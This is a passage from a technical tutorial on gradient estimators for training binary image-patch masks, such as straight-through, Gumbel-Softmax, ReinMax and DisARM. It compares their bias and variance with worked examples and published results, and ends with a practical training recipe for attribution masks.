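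In the one-patch example, the straight-through estimate always has the right sign but not always the right magnitude. At p = 0.9 it averages −0.915, less than a quarter of the true value. Without a penalty on mask size, this error only slows training. With λ = 1, keeping the patch lowers the loss by 4 and adds a penalty of 1, so p should rise to 1. Instead, it stops at 0.889, where the estimated benefit has fallen to 1. The expected loss plus penalty is then 1.351, compared with 1.018 for always keeping the patch. For every λ between 0.144 and 7.856, the mask likewise stays random, although a hard mask would be better.

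A fixed threshold doesn't avoid this. With λ = 1 and the patch kept, the total slope is 0.856, so the score falls slowly until the mask removes the patch. The total slope then becomes −6.856, and the score rises quickly until the patch returns. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the mask keeps flipping and includes the patch in about 89% of steps.

Rounding the final probability at 0.5 gives the right mask in both cases, since 0.889 rounds to kept and 0.45 to hidden. This works because both losses are convex and the estimator is exact for them at p = 0.5. The estimator's average rises with p, so the probability at which it cancels the penalty is on the correct side of 0.5.

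Rounding can fail when the loss drops more abruptly. With the loss ln(1 + exp(4 − 20s)) and λ = 5, keeping the patch lowers the loss by only 4.018, which is less than λ, so the patch should be hidden. But training settles at p = 0.745, and rounding keeps the patch. The rounded mask should therefore be tested separately, including against masks that differ from it in a single patch.

### When the sign is right

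The quadratic example shows that the estimator can have the wrong sign even with a single layer of binary units, such as a patch mask. This contradicts Bengio and colleagues' statement that the sign is right in the single-layer case.

The claim does hold if the loss is monotone in the mask value, meaning it only falls or only rises as the patch fades in. The slope at each end is then either zero or of the same sign as the total change. With several patches, the direction must also stay the same no matter which other patches are visible. Otherwise the estimator may give too much weight to the cases where the patch helps, relative to those where it hurts.

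A loss that is lowest for a half-faded patch breaks this condition, and image classifiers could plausibly produce one. A fully visible patch might contain a distracting object, and hiding the patch might leave a sharp black square, so that a faded version gives a lower loss than either.

The bias is harder to notice when the loss has the opposite shape. With the loss 1 − (s − 0.45)², keeping the patch gives a loss 0.1 lower than removing it, but keeping only a small fraction of it gives a higher loss than removing it. The gradient estimate averages −2(p − 0.45), so any training run that starts below 0.45 drives the keep probability to zero. The resulting mask is hard but has the wrong value, and the probabilities don't reveal the mistake.

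Shekhovtsov and Yanush repeat an example in which the straight-through estimate has the wrong sign at every keep probability. The loss s − sin(2πs) rises by 1 when the patch appears, but its slope at both ends is 1 − 2π, or about −5.3. They also prove that, for any network with mask values of 0 and 1, the estimate points in the right direction if its average for each patch is larger than half the fastest rate at which the slope can change. This condition is so demanding that the one-patch example never meets it, even though the estimate there always has the right sign. The estimate would have to exceed 8.

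These failures depend on how the loss is defined between 0 and 1, not on its values for hard masks. Since s² = s when s is 0 or 1, the quadratic loss (s − 0.45)² equals 0.2025 + 0.1s for every hard mask, and the estimator is exact for this linear version. Every loss on binary masks can be rewritten to be linear in each mask value. Shekhovtsov and Yanush do this for squared-error losses, but note that finding the linear form is intractable in most other cases, including deep classifiers. Two classifiers could therefore give the same outputs for all 2¹⁹⁶ hard masks, and straight-through training could still produce different masks for them because their outputs differ on faded patches.

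### What the estimate measures in an image

When the mask acts on pixels, the derivative ∂L/∂mᵢ is a sum over the colour values in patch i. Each term is the difference between the image and the filler, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. The sum measures the effect of fading a kept patch slightly towards the filler, or of making a hidden patch faintly visible. But the size penalty should be weighed against the effect of removing the whole patch.

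The difference is largest when the classifier is confident. In the one-patch example, the probability of the correct class is 98.2% with the patch and 1.8% without it. Fading the patch by 1% raises the loss by only about 0.0015. At that rate, removing the patch would raise the loss by 0.15, but it actually raises it by 4. So a patch that decides the prediction on its own can look almost irrelevant while it is fully visible.

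If the same evidence is spread over many patches, the bias nearly disappears. Suppose the loss depends on the average of 196 mask values, as ln(1 + exp(4 − 8 × average)). One patch changes the exponent by only 0.04, and the estimator's expected value is within about 2% of the true gradient. Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove a similar result for binary units that feed into a randomly initialised layer with normalised weights. Their bound on how quickly the slope changes falls with the square root of the number of units. In an audit, the bias therefore matters most for small, decisive cues, such as a watermark or a hospital's label on a scan.

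Attention adds to the curvature from the rest of the network. In the earlier example with bird, water and sky patches, restoring the hidden water raises its attention weight from 0 to 0.42. In the weighted form of attention, which accepts soft masks, the weight rises at a rate of 0.73 when the water is hidden and 0.24 when it is fully visible. Linear extrapolation therefore overstates the change in weight from the hidden state and understates it from the visible state.

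### Why training must process hidden patches

The estimator needs L′(0), the slope for a patch that is currently hidden. That slope depends on what the patch contains, so the computation has to include the patch even though its mask value is zero.

If training deletes the hidden tokens, a hidden patch gets no gradient from the loss. In the one-patch example, the average estimate shrinks to p L′(1), which is −0.13 at p = 0.9 and −0.014 at p = 0.1. With λ = 1, the penalty outweighs this estimate at every keep probability, so p falls to zero and training hides a patch that it should keep. Setting the attention scores of hidden tokens to −∞ causes the same problem, because their attention weights are then a constant zero.

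There are two ways to keep the gradient. The simpler one is to replace the hidden pixels with a filler and process all 196 tokens. The other is to use the weighted form of attention in every layer. With this form, visible tokens give a hidden token no weight, but the hidden token still attends to them, so it has an up-to-date key and value in each layer. Both methods take as much computation as processing the full image. Deleting tokens saves computation only after training. If training used a filler, switching to deletion changes how patches are hidden, so the finished masks need another test.

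### Why people use it anyway

The mean squared error of a gradient estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. In the one-patch example at p = 0.9, the true gradient for the logit is −0.36. The straight-through estimate has a bias of 0.28 but little variance, and its mean squared error is 0.12. The score-function estimator without a baseline has no bias, but its mean squared error is 1.18, about ten times as large. Averaging over more draws reduces the variance but not the bias, so the score-function estimator is more accurate with about 15 or more draws.

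The straight-through estimator's advantage in noise grows with the number of patches, because backpropagation computes each patch's own slope. The loss for the 196 additive patches of the previous section is linear, so a single mask gives the exact gradient for every patch.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues argue for accepting a small bias on these grounds. They add that the gradient's bias no longer matters once a network has reached 100% training accuracy. This second argument does not apply to masks with a size penalty, because the best mask balances the loss against the penalty, and a biased gradient shifts that balance however long training runs.

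The 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues included an early experiment on a task close to mask learning. A network with 2,000 hidden units classified handwritten digits, and a smaller network switched individual units on or off based on the image. A penalty kept about 10% of the units on per image. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased score-function version and 1.60% for an ordinary network with similarly sparse gates but no randomness.

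The gap between the straight-through and unbiased versions is about 50 digits out of this dataset's 10,000 test images. The experiment covered one easy dataset and measured only the classifier's accuracy. It could not show whether the gates had selected the right units, because the correct selection was unknown. A mask meant as evidence about a classifier has to select the right patches, which is a stricter standard than accuracy.

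Shekhovtsov and Yanush trained autoencoders to compress newsgroup posts into codes of 8, 64 or 256 binary values. They compared each estimator's gradient with a reference gradient averaged over 1,000 draws of ARM, the unbiased method based on paired masks. The biased estimators' gradients consistently pointed in wrong directions with short codes but became more accurate with longer ones, as the theory predicts. The identity and fixed-threshold versions were less accurate than the random version with the sigmoid's slope.

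The experiment also suggests a remedy. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, Shekhovtsov and Yanush switched every run to ARM with ten draws per step. Some straight-through runs had appeared to make no progress, and their loss had even increased, but it fell rapidly after the switch. The biased estimator had brought the weights close to a good solution and then kept them slightly away from it. The same schedule suits patch masks, with the straight-through estimator used first and an unbiased one such as DisARM used to finish. The final phase can correct probabilities that have settled at intermediate values, such as the 0.889 above. It is less likely to help a patch whose keep probability is already close to zero, because the unbiased estimators rarely get a useful signal there.

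### BinMask

The fixed-threshold version can work well for selecting inputs. Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, give each input a score, keep the input if its score is at least zero, and treat the threshold as the identity in the backward pass. The scores train together with the network's weights. Masking out an input doesn't erase the weights applied to it, so the input can return later with roughly the same weights.

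Several details address these problems. The scores stay between −1 and 1, so that no input's score moves too far from the threshold to return. The mask doesn't change during the first tenth of training, while the weights are still unstable. For selecting inputs, Jia and Rinard also lowered the starting score from 0.3 to 0.02. With the higher value, networks fitted their small training sets before any input had been removed, and the gradients for the mask became uninformative. The same flattening makes a decisive patch appear unimportant when the classifier is confident.

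The mask can still flip from one step to the next, so the result depends on when training stops. Jia and Rinard therefore keep a running average of the mask, with 90% of the weight on its previous value, and select the inputs whose average is at least 0.5. If the user asks for a particular number of inputs, the method searches for a λ that selects that many.

BinMask was tested on six benchmarks involving gene expression, text, speech and handwritten digits, with a new network trained on the selected inputs each time. It had the best average accuracy on five of them. On the sixth, a text dataset, a classical statistical score did better, with 94.5% against 92.9%. On digits with a convolutional network, BinMask reached 96.5%, compared with 95.7% for stochastic gates, a method that trains with random, partly open gates. Using all 784 pixels gave 99.2%.

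BinMask also reached a clear decision more often than stochastic gates. Jia and Rinard counted a mask as converged if no more than 20% of its values lay between 0.15 and 0.85. By this measure, 75% of BinMask's masks converged, compared with 8.9% for stochastic gates. The comparison is not exact, because BinMask's values are averages over recent steps, while those for stochastic gates are probabilities. BinMask learned one mask for a whole dataset, so it selected the same pixel positions in every digit. A selector has to choose different patches for each photograph, and these results do not show how well a fixed threshold would work for that task.

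## Relaxed sampling and lower-bias estimators

The straight-through estimator is biased because it uses the slope of the loss only where a patch is fully visible or fully hidden. Two kinds of method reduce this bias with about the same amount of computation. One kind shows the classifier partly faded patches during training, which gives slopes at intermediate levels of visibility. The other keeps the masks binary and weights the slopes at the two extremes differently.

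### The keep probability as a soft mask

The simplest method skips the random draw and gives the classifier the keep probabilities as soft mask values, which the user rounds to 0 or 1 after training. The gradient has no noise, but it is for L(p), the loss of a faded image, rather than the average loss over hard masks.

In the one-patch example with λ = 1, the soft mask settles at 0.743, where loss plus penalty is 0.877. Both hard masks do worse, with 1.018 for keeping the patch and 4.018 for hiding it. Rounding the soft mask still gives the better hard mask here, but it can fail when there are many patches. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + exp(4 − 8 × average)) over 196 mask values, and λ = 0.0255. If all the values start equal, gradient descent brings each to 0.436, where loss plus penalty totals 3.16. A threshold of 0.5 then hides the whole image and raises the total to 4.02, while a threshold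 below 0.436 keeps the whole image and raises it to 5.02. A hard mask that keeps any 85 patches would also reach 3.16, but no threshold can produce one because all the values are equal.

Real patches are rarely this interchangeable, but a trained mask with many middling values has the same problem. It is safer to rank the patches by mask value, keep the top k for several choices of k, and run the classifier on each hard mask.

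The gap between soft and hard masks shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, prove a bound of this kind for an image generator that passes on an average of its possible outputs instead of sampling one. The error in the loss is at most half the largest curvature times the variance, which for a patch is p(1 − p). The bound doesn't cover the gradient, which can still be far off. In the one-patch example at p = 0.99, the soft mask's loss of 0.020 is close to the true average of 0.058, but the slopes are −0.16 and −4.

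### Gumbel-Softmax: a random soft mask

The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation keeps the random draw but smooths its jump. It starts from an exact way of drawing a hard value. Take the log-probabilities of "keep" and "hide", add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each, and choose the larger sum. Only the difference between the two sums matters. The log-probabilities differ by the logit a, and the two Gumbel numbers differ by a logistic random number, which a computer can draw as ln u − ln(1 − u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. The patch is therefore kept when

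a + ln u − ln(1 − u) > 0,

which happens when u is above 1 − p, and so with probability p. Replacing this yes-or-no test with a sigmoid gives the soft value

s = σ((a + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / T),

where T is the temperature. This is the soft value that REBAR uses to reduce noise. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, trained on such samples directly. Maddison, Mnih and Teh introduced the same relaxation at the same time and called it the Concrete distribution.

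Since u does not depend on a, backpropagation can differentiate a single draw:

∂s/∂a = s(1 − s)/T.

Suppose the logit is 0.85 (a keep probability of 0.70) and the temperature is 0.1. If u = 0.2, the sum inside the sigmoid is 0.85 − 1.386 = −0.536. Dividing by 0.1 gives −5.36, so s = 0.0047 and the derivative is 0.046. If u = 0.3, the sum is 0.85 − 0.847 = 0.003, so s = 0.507 and the derivative is 2.5. Raising u from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore makes the derivative 54 times as large. At u = 0.5, the derivative is 0.002.

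The true derivative of the keep probability is p(1 − p) = 0.210. The table compares it with the draws at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Average derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 1.9 |

At a temperature of 1, every draw gives a similar derivative, but the average is 26% too low. At 0.01, the average is correct, but only about 3% of draws give a derivative above the average, and most of the rest are close to zero.

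Low temperatures also remove the bias caused by curvature. The gradient estimate is L′(s) × s(1 − s)/T, with the slope L′ taken at the soft value s. At a low temperature, almost all of the estimate comes from draws in which the patch is partly faded, and these draws cover the whole range from hidden to visible. The estimate therefore averages to p(1 − p) times the integral of the slope, L(1) − L(0), which is the correct gradient.

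### What low temperatures cost

In *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, Shekhovtsov (2021) proves that this pattern is general. As T approaches zero, the bias shrinks in proportion to T, or to T² if the loss is linear, while the variance grows in proportion to 1/T. The chance that a draw's gradient exceeds any fixed small size shrinks roughly in proportion to T.

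Gradually lowering the temperature from 1 does not avoid the problem, because nonzero gradients still become rare once the temperature is low. At a very low temperature, every gradient computed during training may be numerically zero. Jang and colleagues lowered the temperature only to 0.5.

BayesBiNN, a published method for training networks with binary weights, appeared to contradict this by getting good results at a temperature of 10⁻¹⁰. Shekhovtsov traced these results to a technical constant, also 10⁻¹⁰, in the published code. The constant far outweighed the true derivative, so the program was in effect a fixed-threshold straight-through estimator with no randomness. Smooth training at a very low temperature is therefore a reason to check the code for such constants.

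With soft samples, the gradient for one patch comes from an image in which the other patches are faded too. A predictor trained alongside the mask learns to classify these faded images, and may do worse on the hard masks it receives later.

### The hard version

Jang and colleagues' remedy, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, gives the classifier the hard value m and uses the soft value's derivative in the backward pass:

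ĝ = L′(m) × s(1 − s)/T.

In the code of the previous section, s takes the place of p in the line that builds the mask. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes straight-through variants in general as different choices of the smooth function that carries the gradient. As with plain straight-through, training must process the hidden patches so that they get a gradient.

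The classifier now receives only hard masks, but training loses the slopes from partly faded patches. Shekhovtsov proves that, as T approaches zero, the hard version becomes unbiased for quadratic losses, while its variance still grows as 1/T. The derivative is large only when the draw is close to the boundary, where the patch is equally likely to fall on either side. The two end slopes therefore get equal weight, and the average estimate approaches

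p(1 − p) × (L′(0) + L′(1))/2.

Plain straight-through instead weights the end slopes by 1 − p and p.

Equal weighting does not help with every loss. In the earlier example of an abrupt loss, ln(1 + exp(4 − 20s)) with λ = 5, the patch should be hidden. The end slopes are −19.6 and almost 0, so averaging them gives an estimated benefit of 9.8 for keeping the patch, more than twice the true benefit. Training would therefore drive the keep probability to 1. Plain straight-through stopped at 0.745, which at least showed that the choice was unresolved. The soft version at a low temperature would estimate the benefit correctly and hide the patch.

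The temperature can also distort the size penalty. At T = 1 and p = 0.5, the average derivative of s is 1/6 instead of 1/4. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the keep probabilities, its gradient still has the factor of 1/4, so the penalty has 1.5 times the weight it should have relative to a linear loss. Multiplying λ by the sum of the sampled values instead, with the same backward derivative, restores the balance.

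### The hard concrete gate

A soft sample is never exactly 0 or 1. Louizos, Welling and Kingma changed this in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017), which introduced the hard concrete gate. The gate stretches the soft sample to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it:

gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

With a logit of 0.85 and their temperature of 2/3, the gate is exactly 0 in 8% of draws, exactly 1 in 32%, and between 0 and 1 in the other 60%. De Cao and colleagues used this gate in DiffMask.

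The probability that the gate is open at all is σ(a − T ln(0.1/1.1)), or σ(a + 1.60) at this temperature. The size penalty can therefore penalize every patch that is not fully hidden, and its gradient can be computed without sampling. However, the loss gives no gradient on draws that the gate clips. At a logit of −5, the gate is open in only 3% of draws, so the loss rarely gives a gradient that could restore a patch hidden by mistake.

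After training, the usual rule replaces s with σ(a). A logit of 0.85 then gives a gate of 0.74, so the mask is still soft.

### Averaging over the noise

In the hard version, many values of u give the same mask but different derivatives. With a logit of 0.85, every u below 0.299 hides the patch, but at T = 0.1 the derivative is 0.046 at u = 0.2 and nearly 2.5 just below the boundary. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, so the difference between the derivatives is noise.

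*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) introduces the Gumbel-Rao estimator. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces an estimate with its average over randomness that does not affect the result, as DisARM does for pairs of masks. The Gumbel-Rao estimator draws the hard value, then draws K values of the noise that could have produced it and averages their derivatives, running the classifier only once. It has the same bias as the straight-through estimator, and Paulus and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is never higher.

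One of their tasks was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by choosing a parse tree, which determines the order in which a network combines the symbols. On expressions of up to ten symbols, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the hard version's accuracy from 65.8% to 38.8%. With ten noise draws, Gumbel-Rao scored 66.7% at temperature 1 and 66.4% at 0.01. None of their tests involved image masks.

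The other task was to train variational autoencoders on handwritten digits. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) for codes made of binary variables, the case closest to a patch mask.

| Estimator | Batches of 20 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Score function with a running-average baseline | 202.6 | 121.4 |
| Straight-through | 105.5 | 103.1 |
| Hard Gumbel-Softmax | 100.7 | 97.1 |
| Gumbel-Rao, 1,000 noise draws | 100.5 | 97.0 |
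| Soft Gumbel-Softmax | 98.2 | 96.4 |

The averaging barely helped here, and the soft version did best. Paulus and colleagues tuned the temperature for each estimator, so the hard version was not restricted to low temperatures. They also point out that larger batches average out the same noise. Gumbel-Rao is therefore most useful for small batches, such as a mask fitted to one image. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2022) avoids the repeated draws by using a fixed function of the hard value.

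For a patch mask, as the temperature approaches zero, the averaged derivative approaches (1 − p)/2 if the patch is kept and p/2 if it is hidden. At p = 0.70, these values are 0.15 and 0.35. They are bounded and don't depend on the temperature, so the variance no longer grows without limit.

### ReinMax, a second-order correction

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reached the same result through numerical analysis. It replaces straight-through's extrapolation from one end with Heun's method, which averages the slopes at both ends and is exact for quadratic losses. Its estimator, ReinMax, matches Heun's method on average, although each draw provides the slope at only one end. ReinMax needs no second derivatives and adds almost no computation.

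ReinMax handles variables with any number of options. For a keep-or-hide choice, its formula reduces to

ĝ = L′(1) × (1 − p)/2 if the patch is kept, and L′(0) × p/2 if it is hidden.

These are the weights that Gumbel-Rao approaches at zero temperature. In code, only the line that builds the mask changes:

```
p    = sigmoid(a)
m    = (uniform(N) < p)                            # hard mask
w    = stop_gradient(m * (1 - p) + (1 - m) * p) / 2
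m_st = m + w * (a - stop_gradient(a))              # value m, derivative w
```

The average of w is p(1 − p), so the size penalty can stay as λ times the sum of the keep probabilities.

For binary variables, ReinMax coincides with DARN, an older estimator that Shekhovtsov analysed. It does not always improve on plain straight-through. One of Shekhovtsov's examples, translated to a mask, has the loss |2s − 0.1|, which is 0.1 when the patch is hidden and 1.9 when it is kept. The slopes at the two ends are −2 and 2, so ReinMax averages them to zero, even though hiding the patch lowers the loss. At p = 0.95, plain straight-through happens to give the correct value, 1.8.

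The correction also adds noise. In the one-patch example at p = 0.9, ReinMax's estimate averages to the true logit gradient of −0.36, but a single estimate is −0.007 when the patch is kept and −3.5 when it is hidden. Its variance is 1.12, compared with 0.04 for straight-through, and its mean squared error is about nine times as high. With more than about 14 draws per step, ReinMax is more accurate than straight-through, and large batches help in the same way.

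In Shekhovtsov's experiment on handwritten digits, DARN accumulated much less bias than straight-through, but it diverged at higher learning rates and overfitted. The best final results came from training with straight-through and then switching to ARM with ten draws per step, the same schedule that helped in the earlier experiments on newsgroup posts.

### Making ReinMax less noisy

In an autoencoder experiment by Wang and Bui, the standard deviation of the gradients was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. Their two variants of ReinMax modify the part of its formula that depends on the random draw. ReinMax-Rao replaces that part with a Gumbel-Rao average, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV uses the difference between a single Gumbel-Softmax draw and its average as a control variate. In theory this leaves the bias unchanged, but their implementation omits part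 of a derivative, so its bias falls between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao.

All their tests used autoencoders for handwritten digits, with variables that each had 4 to 64 options. The table gives test losses for three of the six settings.

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 options | 24 variables, 4 options | 8 variables, 64 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.0 | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Hard Gumbel-Softmax | 128.7 | 103.8 | 106.0 |
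| Gumbel-Rao | 127.6 | 102.9 | 113.7 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 103.3 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 102.5 | 103.0 |

Most of the improvement over straight-through comes from ReinMax itself, and the new variants change the loss by about one point at most. Plain ReinMax did best with four options per variable, the setting closest to a keep-or-hide choice. The variants are also slower, because Gumbel-Rao averaging takes about three times as long in these small networks. With a large image classifier, the averaging would be a small part of the running time.

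Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two end slopes unequally and found that equal weights worked best. They explain this with the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve by drawing a straight line between its ends. A more accurate rule would need either the slope for a half-faded patch or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

### The best estimator of this kind

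Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, unify these separately invented estimators in a single family. An estimator belongs to the family if its estimate for a sum of two losses is the sum of its estimates for each, and if it is unbiased for every linear loss. Straight-through, DARN and ReinMax all qualify. Hooper and Shekhovtsov then look for the estimator in this family with the lowest variance, using a simplified stand-in for the variance. Their "hard" solution must also be unbiased for quadratic losses, while their "soft" solution only penalizes quadratic bias, with a weight the user chooses. They also prove that ReinMax and the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Rao are the same estimator for any number of options.

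A single patch shows why there is little left to improve in the binary case. An estimator that uses only the slope at the drawn value has two free weights, w₁ for a kept patch and w₀ for a hidden one. It is unbiased for linear losses if p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀ = p(1 − p). To be unbiased for quadratic losses as well, it also needs w₁ = (1 − p)/2, which makes w₀ = p/2. Only these weights, which are the ones ReinMax uses, meet both conditions.

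The remaining choice is how much to blend ReinMax's weights with straight-through's, which are p(1 − p) for both outcomes. In the one-patch example at p = 0.9, an equal blend halves straight-through's bias from 0.28 to 0.14. Its variance is 0.40, compared with 0.04 for straight-through and 1.12 for ReinMax. Averaging more draws per step reduces the variance but not the bias, so the share of ReinMax can rise with the number of draws.

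Hooper and Shekhovtsov tested their estimators on synthetic problems and on autoencoders with discrete codes, but not on image masks. They report that the estimators balanced bias and variance better than existing methods on the synthetic problems, and that the autoencoders trained better.

### Selecting a fixed number of patches

All these estimators decide on each patch separately, so the number of kept patches varies. *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition* (Cordonnier, Mahendran and colleagues, 2021) instead selects exactly K patches. A small network scores the patches, often from a lower-resolution copy of the image, and a larger network processes the K highest-scoring ones at full resolution.

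Choosing the top K is as abrupt as a threshold, so training smooths it with the perturbed maximum method:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the scores and select the top K. Repeat this 500 times.
2. Average the 500 selections and extract patches with these averages as weights.
3. In the backward pass, estimate how the average selection depends on the scores from the noise values and the selections they produced.

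Suppose K = 1 and two patches have scores of 0.60 and 0.50. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the first patch ranks first about 92% of the time, so the large network receives a blend of 92% of the first patch and 8% of the second. With noise of 0.01, the first patch ranks first every time and the scorer gets no gradient. The noise level therefore plays the same role as the temperature. The 500 repetitions take little compute because they only sort scores, and the large network processes only one set of K patches.

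The network trains on blends of patches but is tested on single patches, so Cordonnier and colleagues steadily reduced the noise to zero during training. On photographs of Swedish roads with 2,028 candidate patches, their method read speed limits with 91.7% accuracy when it selected five, about the same as an earlier method that samples patches (91.1%). A network applied to the whole image reached 63.0%, no better than always choosing the most common class.

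The method has no λ to tune, but it selects K patches even from an image that needs only one. It also does not favour the core region. In an experiment on bird species, the scorer selected watermarks and pieces of background that let the model memorise the training images. Training was also fragile, and the scorer sometimes became confident about the wrong patches.

### A comparison on image masks

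Most of the evidence so far comes from autoencoders. Tagaris and Stafylopatis (2020) compared estimators on image masks in *Hide-and-Seek*, though the masks covered single pixels instead of patches. They trained a selector (the "hider") and a predictor (the "seeker") together on CIFAR-10. They ran each estimator ten times from scratch and counted a run as successful if it hid at least 90% of the pixels and kept at least 90% of an ordinary classifier's accuracy.

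| Estimator | Successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Straight-through with the sigmoid's slope | 4 |
| Straight-through with a gradually steeper sigmoid | 2 |
| Straight-through as the identity | 1 |
| Score function | 0 |

The score-function estimator's failure fits the earlier calculations, since its noise grows with the number of pixels and each image has 1,024. The sigmoid's slope did better than the identity, as Shekhovtsov and Yanush's analysis would suggest for a selector, but the difference was four successes versus one in ten runs, which could easily be chance. Making the sigmoid steeper resembles lowering a temperature, and steepening it faster gave worse results.

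Tagaris and Stafylopatis also compared random masks with a fixed threshold. In runs that did not collapse, the fixed threshold hid more pixels on average (80% against 65%) at similar accuracy, but its results were more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

They did not test Gumbel-Softmax, Gumbel-Rao or ReinMax. The success criterion also could not show whether the visible pixels were the right ones.

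### Choosing an estimator

For a selector and a classifier that allows backpropagation, a reasonable plan is to start with the straight-through estimator, using the sigmoid's slope, then switch to ReinMax with large batches or several masks per image. DisARM can finish the training if some probabilities are still not close to 0 or 1. This plan is based mainly on theory and on results from autoencoders, so it is worth comparing with soft Gumbel-Softmax on a few images where the right mask is known.

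The passes in the table are runs of the classifier for one estimate.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Passes per step | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, thresholded later | Can be large | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | For a quick ranking of patches |
| Score function, leave-one-out baseline | None | High, grows with the number of patches | 2 forward | When only the classifier's outputs are available |
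| DisARM | None | High, especially near 0 and 1 | 2 forward | As above, or to finish training |
| REBAR | None | Lower than DisARM's if the soft loss tracks the hard one | 3 forward, 2 backward | When bias is unacceptable and the classifier accepts soft masks |
| Straight-through | Grows with the curvature of the loss | Low | 1 forward, 1 backward | To start training |
| Soft Gumbel-Softmax | Falls with the temperature | Grows as 1/T | 1 forward, 1 backward | When the loss changes abruptly as a patch fades in |
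| Hard concrete gate | Similar to soft Gumbel-Softmax | Many draws give no gradient near 0 and 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward | When a soft mask needs exact zeros |
| Hard Gumbel-Softmax | None for quadratic losses as T approaches 0 | Grows as 1/T | 1 forward, 1 backward | When the classifier must receive hard masks, with T between 0.5 and 1 |
| Gumbel-Rao | Same as hard Gumbel-Softmax | Lower, especially at low T | 1 forward, 1 backward | For small batches |
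| ReinMax | None for quadratic losses | Well above straight-through's near 0 and 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward | With large batches or several masks per image |
| Blend of straight-through and ReinMax | In between | In between | 1 forward, 1 backward | When ReinMax is too noisy |
| Perturbed top-K | Falls as the noise is reduced | Rises as the noise is reduced | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus 500 sorts | When every image should keep the same number of patches |

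## Running the training and seeing when it has failed

A failed training run still produces a mask, which can look plausible. The settings therefore matter, and so do tests that distinguish bad masks from good ones.

### One complete run

The run below fits a 14 by 14 mask to one photograph for a frozen classifier. Most settings come from FIDO, Chang and colleagues' method, which took about a minute per image on one graphics card. Settings marked "custom" are common practice or reasonable guesses, and their exact values don't come from a paper.

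1. Freeze the classifier and switch it to its test mode. Record its loss on the full image and on a fully hidden one, for comparison later (custom).
2. Set every keep probability to 0.5. Chang and colleagues found that this sped up training and avoided trivial masks. Fong and colleagues started with the whole image visible instead.
3. At each step, draw eight masks and average their gradients. Eight is custom, but Chang and colleagues got unsatisfactory masks with fewer than four.
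4. Use Gumbel-Softmax with the temperature fixed at 0.1, as they did. Louizos and colleagues fixed theirs at 2/3. Lowering the temperature during training is custom, and neither paper does it. Straight-through and ReinMax can replace Gumbel-Softmax here and have no temperature.
5. Adjust the logits with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Start with a learning rate of 0.05 and lower it linearly over 300 steps.
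6. Choose a target share of kept patches, here 20%, or 39 patches. Start λ at zero. After each step, raise λ by 0.0005 if the average keep probability is above 21%, and lower it by the same amount if the average is below 19%, but never below zero. The margin of one point comes from Bengio and colleagues. The target and the 0.0005 are custom.
7. Keep the patches whose probability is above 0.5, the threshold in FIDO. Also make a second mask from the 39 highest-ranked patches, and run the classifier on both.
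8. Repeat with four random seeds, the number Chang and colleagues used to test stability.

Each seed takes 300 × 8 = 2,400 forward and backward passes.

The learning rate limits how close the mask's keep probabilities can get to 0 or 1. Adam's steps are rarely much larger than the learning rate, so over this schedule a logit can move by about 7.5 in total, enough to raise a keep probability from 0.5 to 0.999. With a learning rate one tenth as large, the probability could only reach 0.68, and no patch would be clearly kept or removed.

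An unbiased estimator may need much smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues trained their gates with the score function at a hundredth of the learning rate they used for the rest of the network. Their straight-through version didn't need a lower rate. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also made the score-function version worse. Adam includes momentum, so plain gradient descent with a smaller step is worth trying for a final phase with DisARM.

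A selector needs different settings. Nalmpantis and colleagues started Vision DiffMask with about 30% of the image hidden and trained it on batches of 16 images. The learning rate was 0.00002 for the gates and 0.3 for the multiplier that enforces the limit on the loss. Training on CIFAR-10 took ten hours.

### Reaching the target share

A fixed λ is hard to choose because the share of kept patches may barely change as λ rises and then collapse. Suppose each of the 196 patches lowers the loss by 0.0204, as in the additive example. Any λ below 0.0204 keeps the whole image and any λ above it hides all of it, so trying more values will not produce a 20% mask.

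*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers with gates that switch off parts of the network. With a fixed penalty, more than 80% of the gates stayed open while λ rose by several orders of magnitude, then the share suddenly fell below 40%. In a smaller network, a systematic search for the λ that leaves half the gates open took at least six complete training runs.

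They fixed the target and let λ change during training, starting at zero and growing in proportion to how far the share is above the target. On ImageNet, with targets between 30% and 90%, a single limit for the whole network brought the final share within one percentage point of the target each time.

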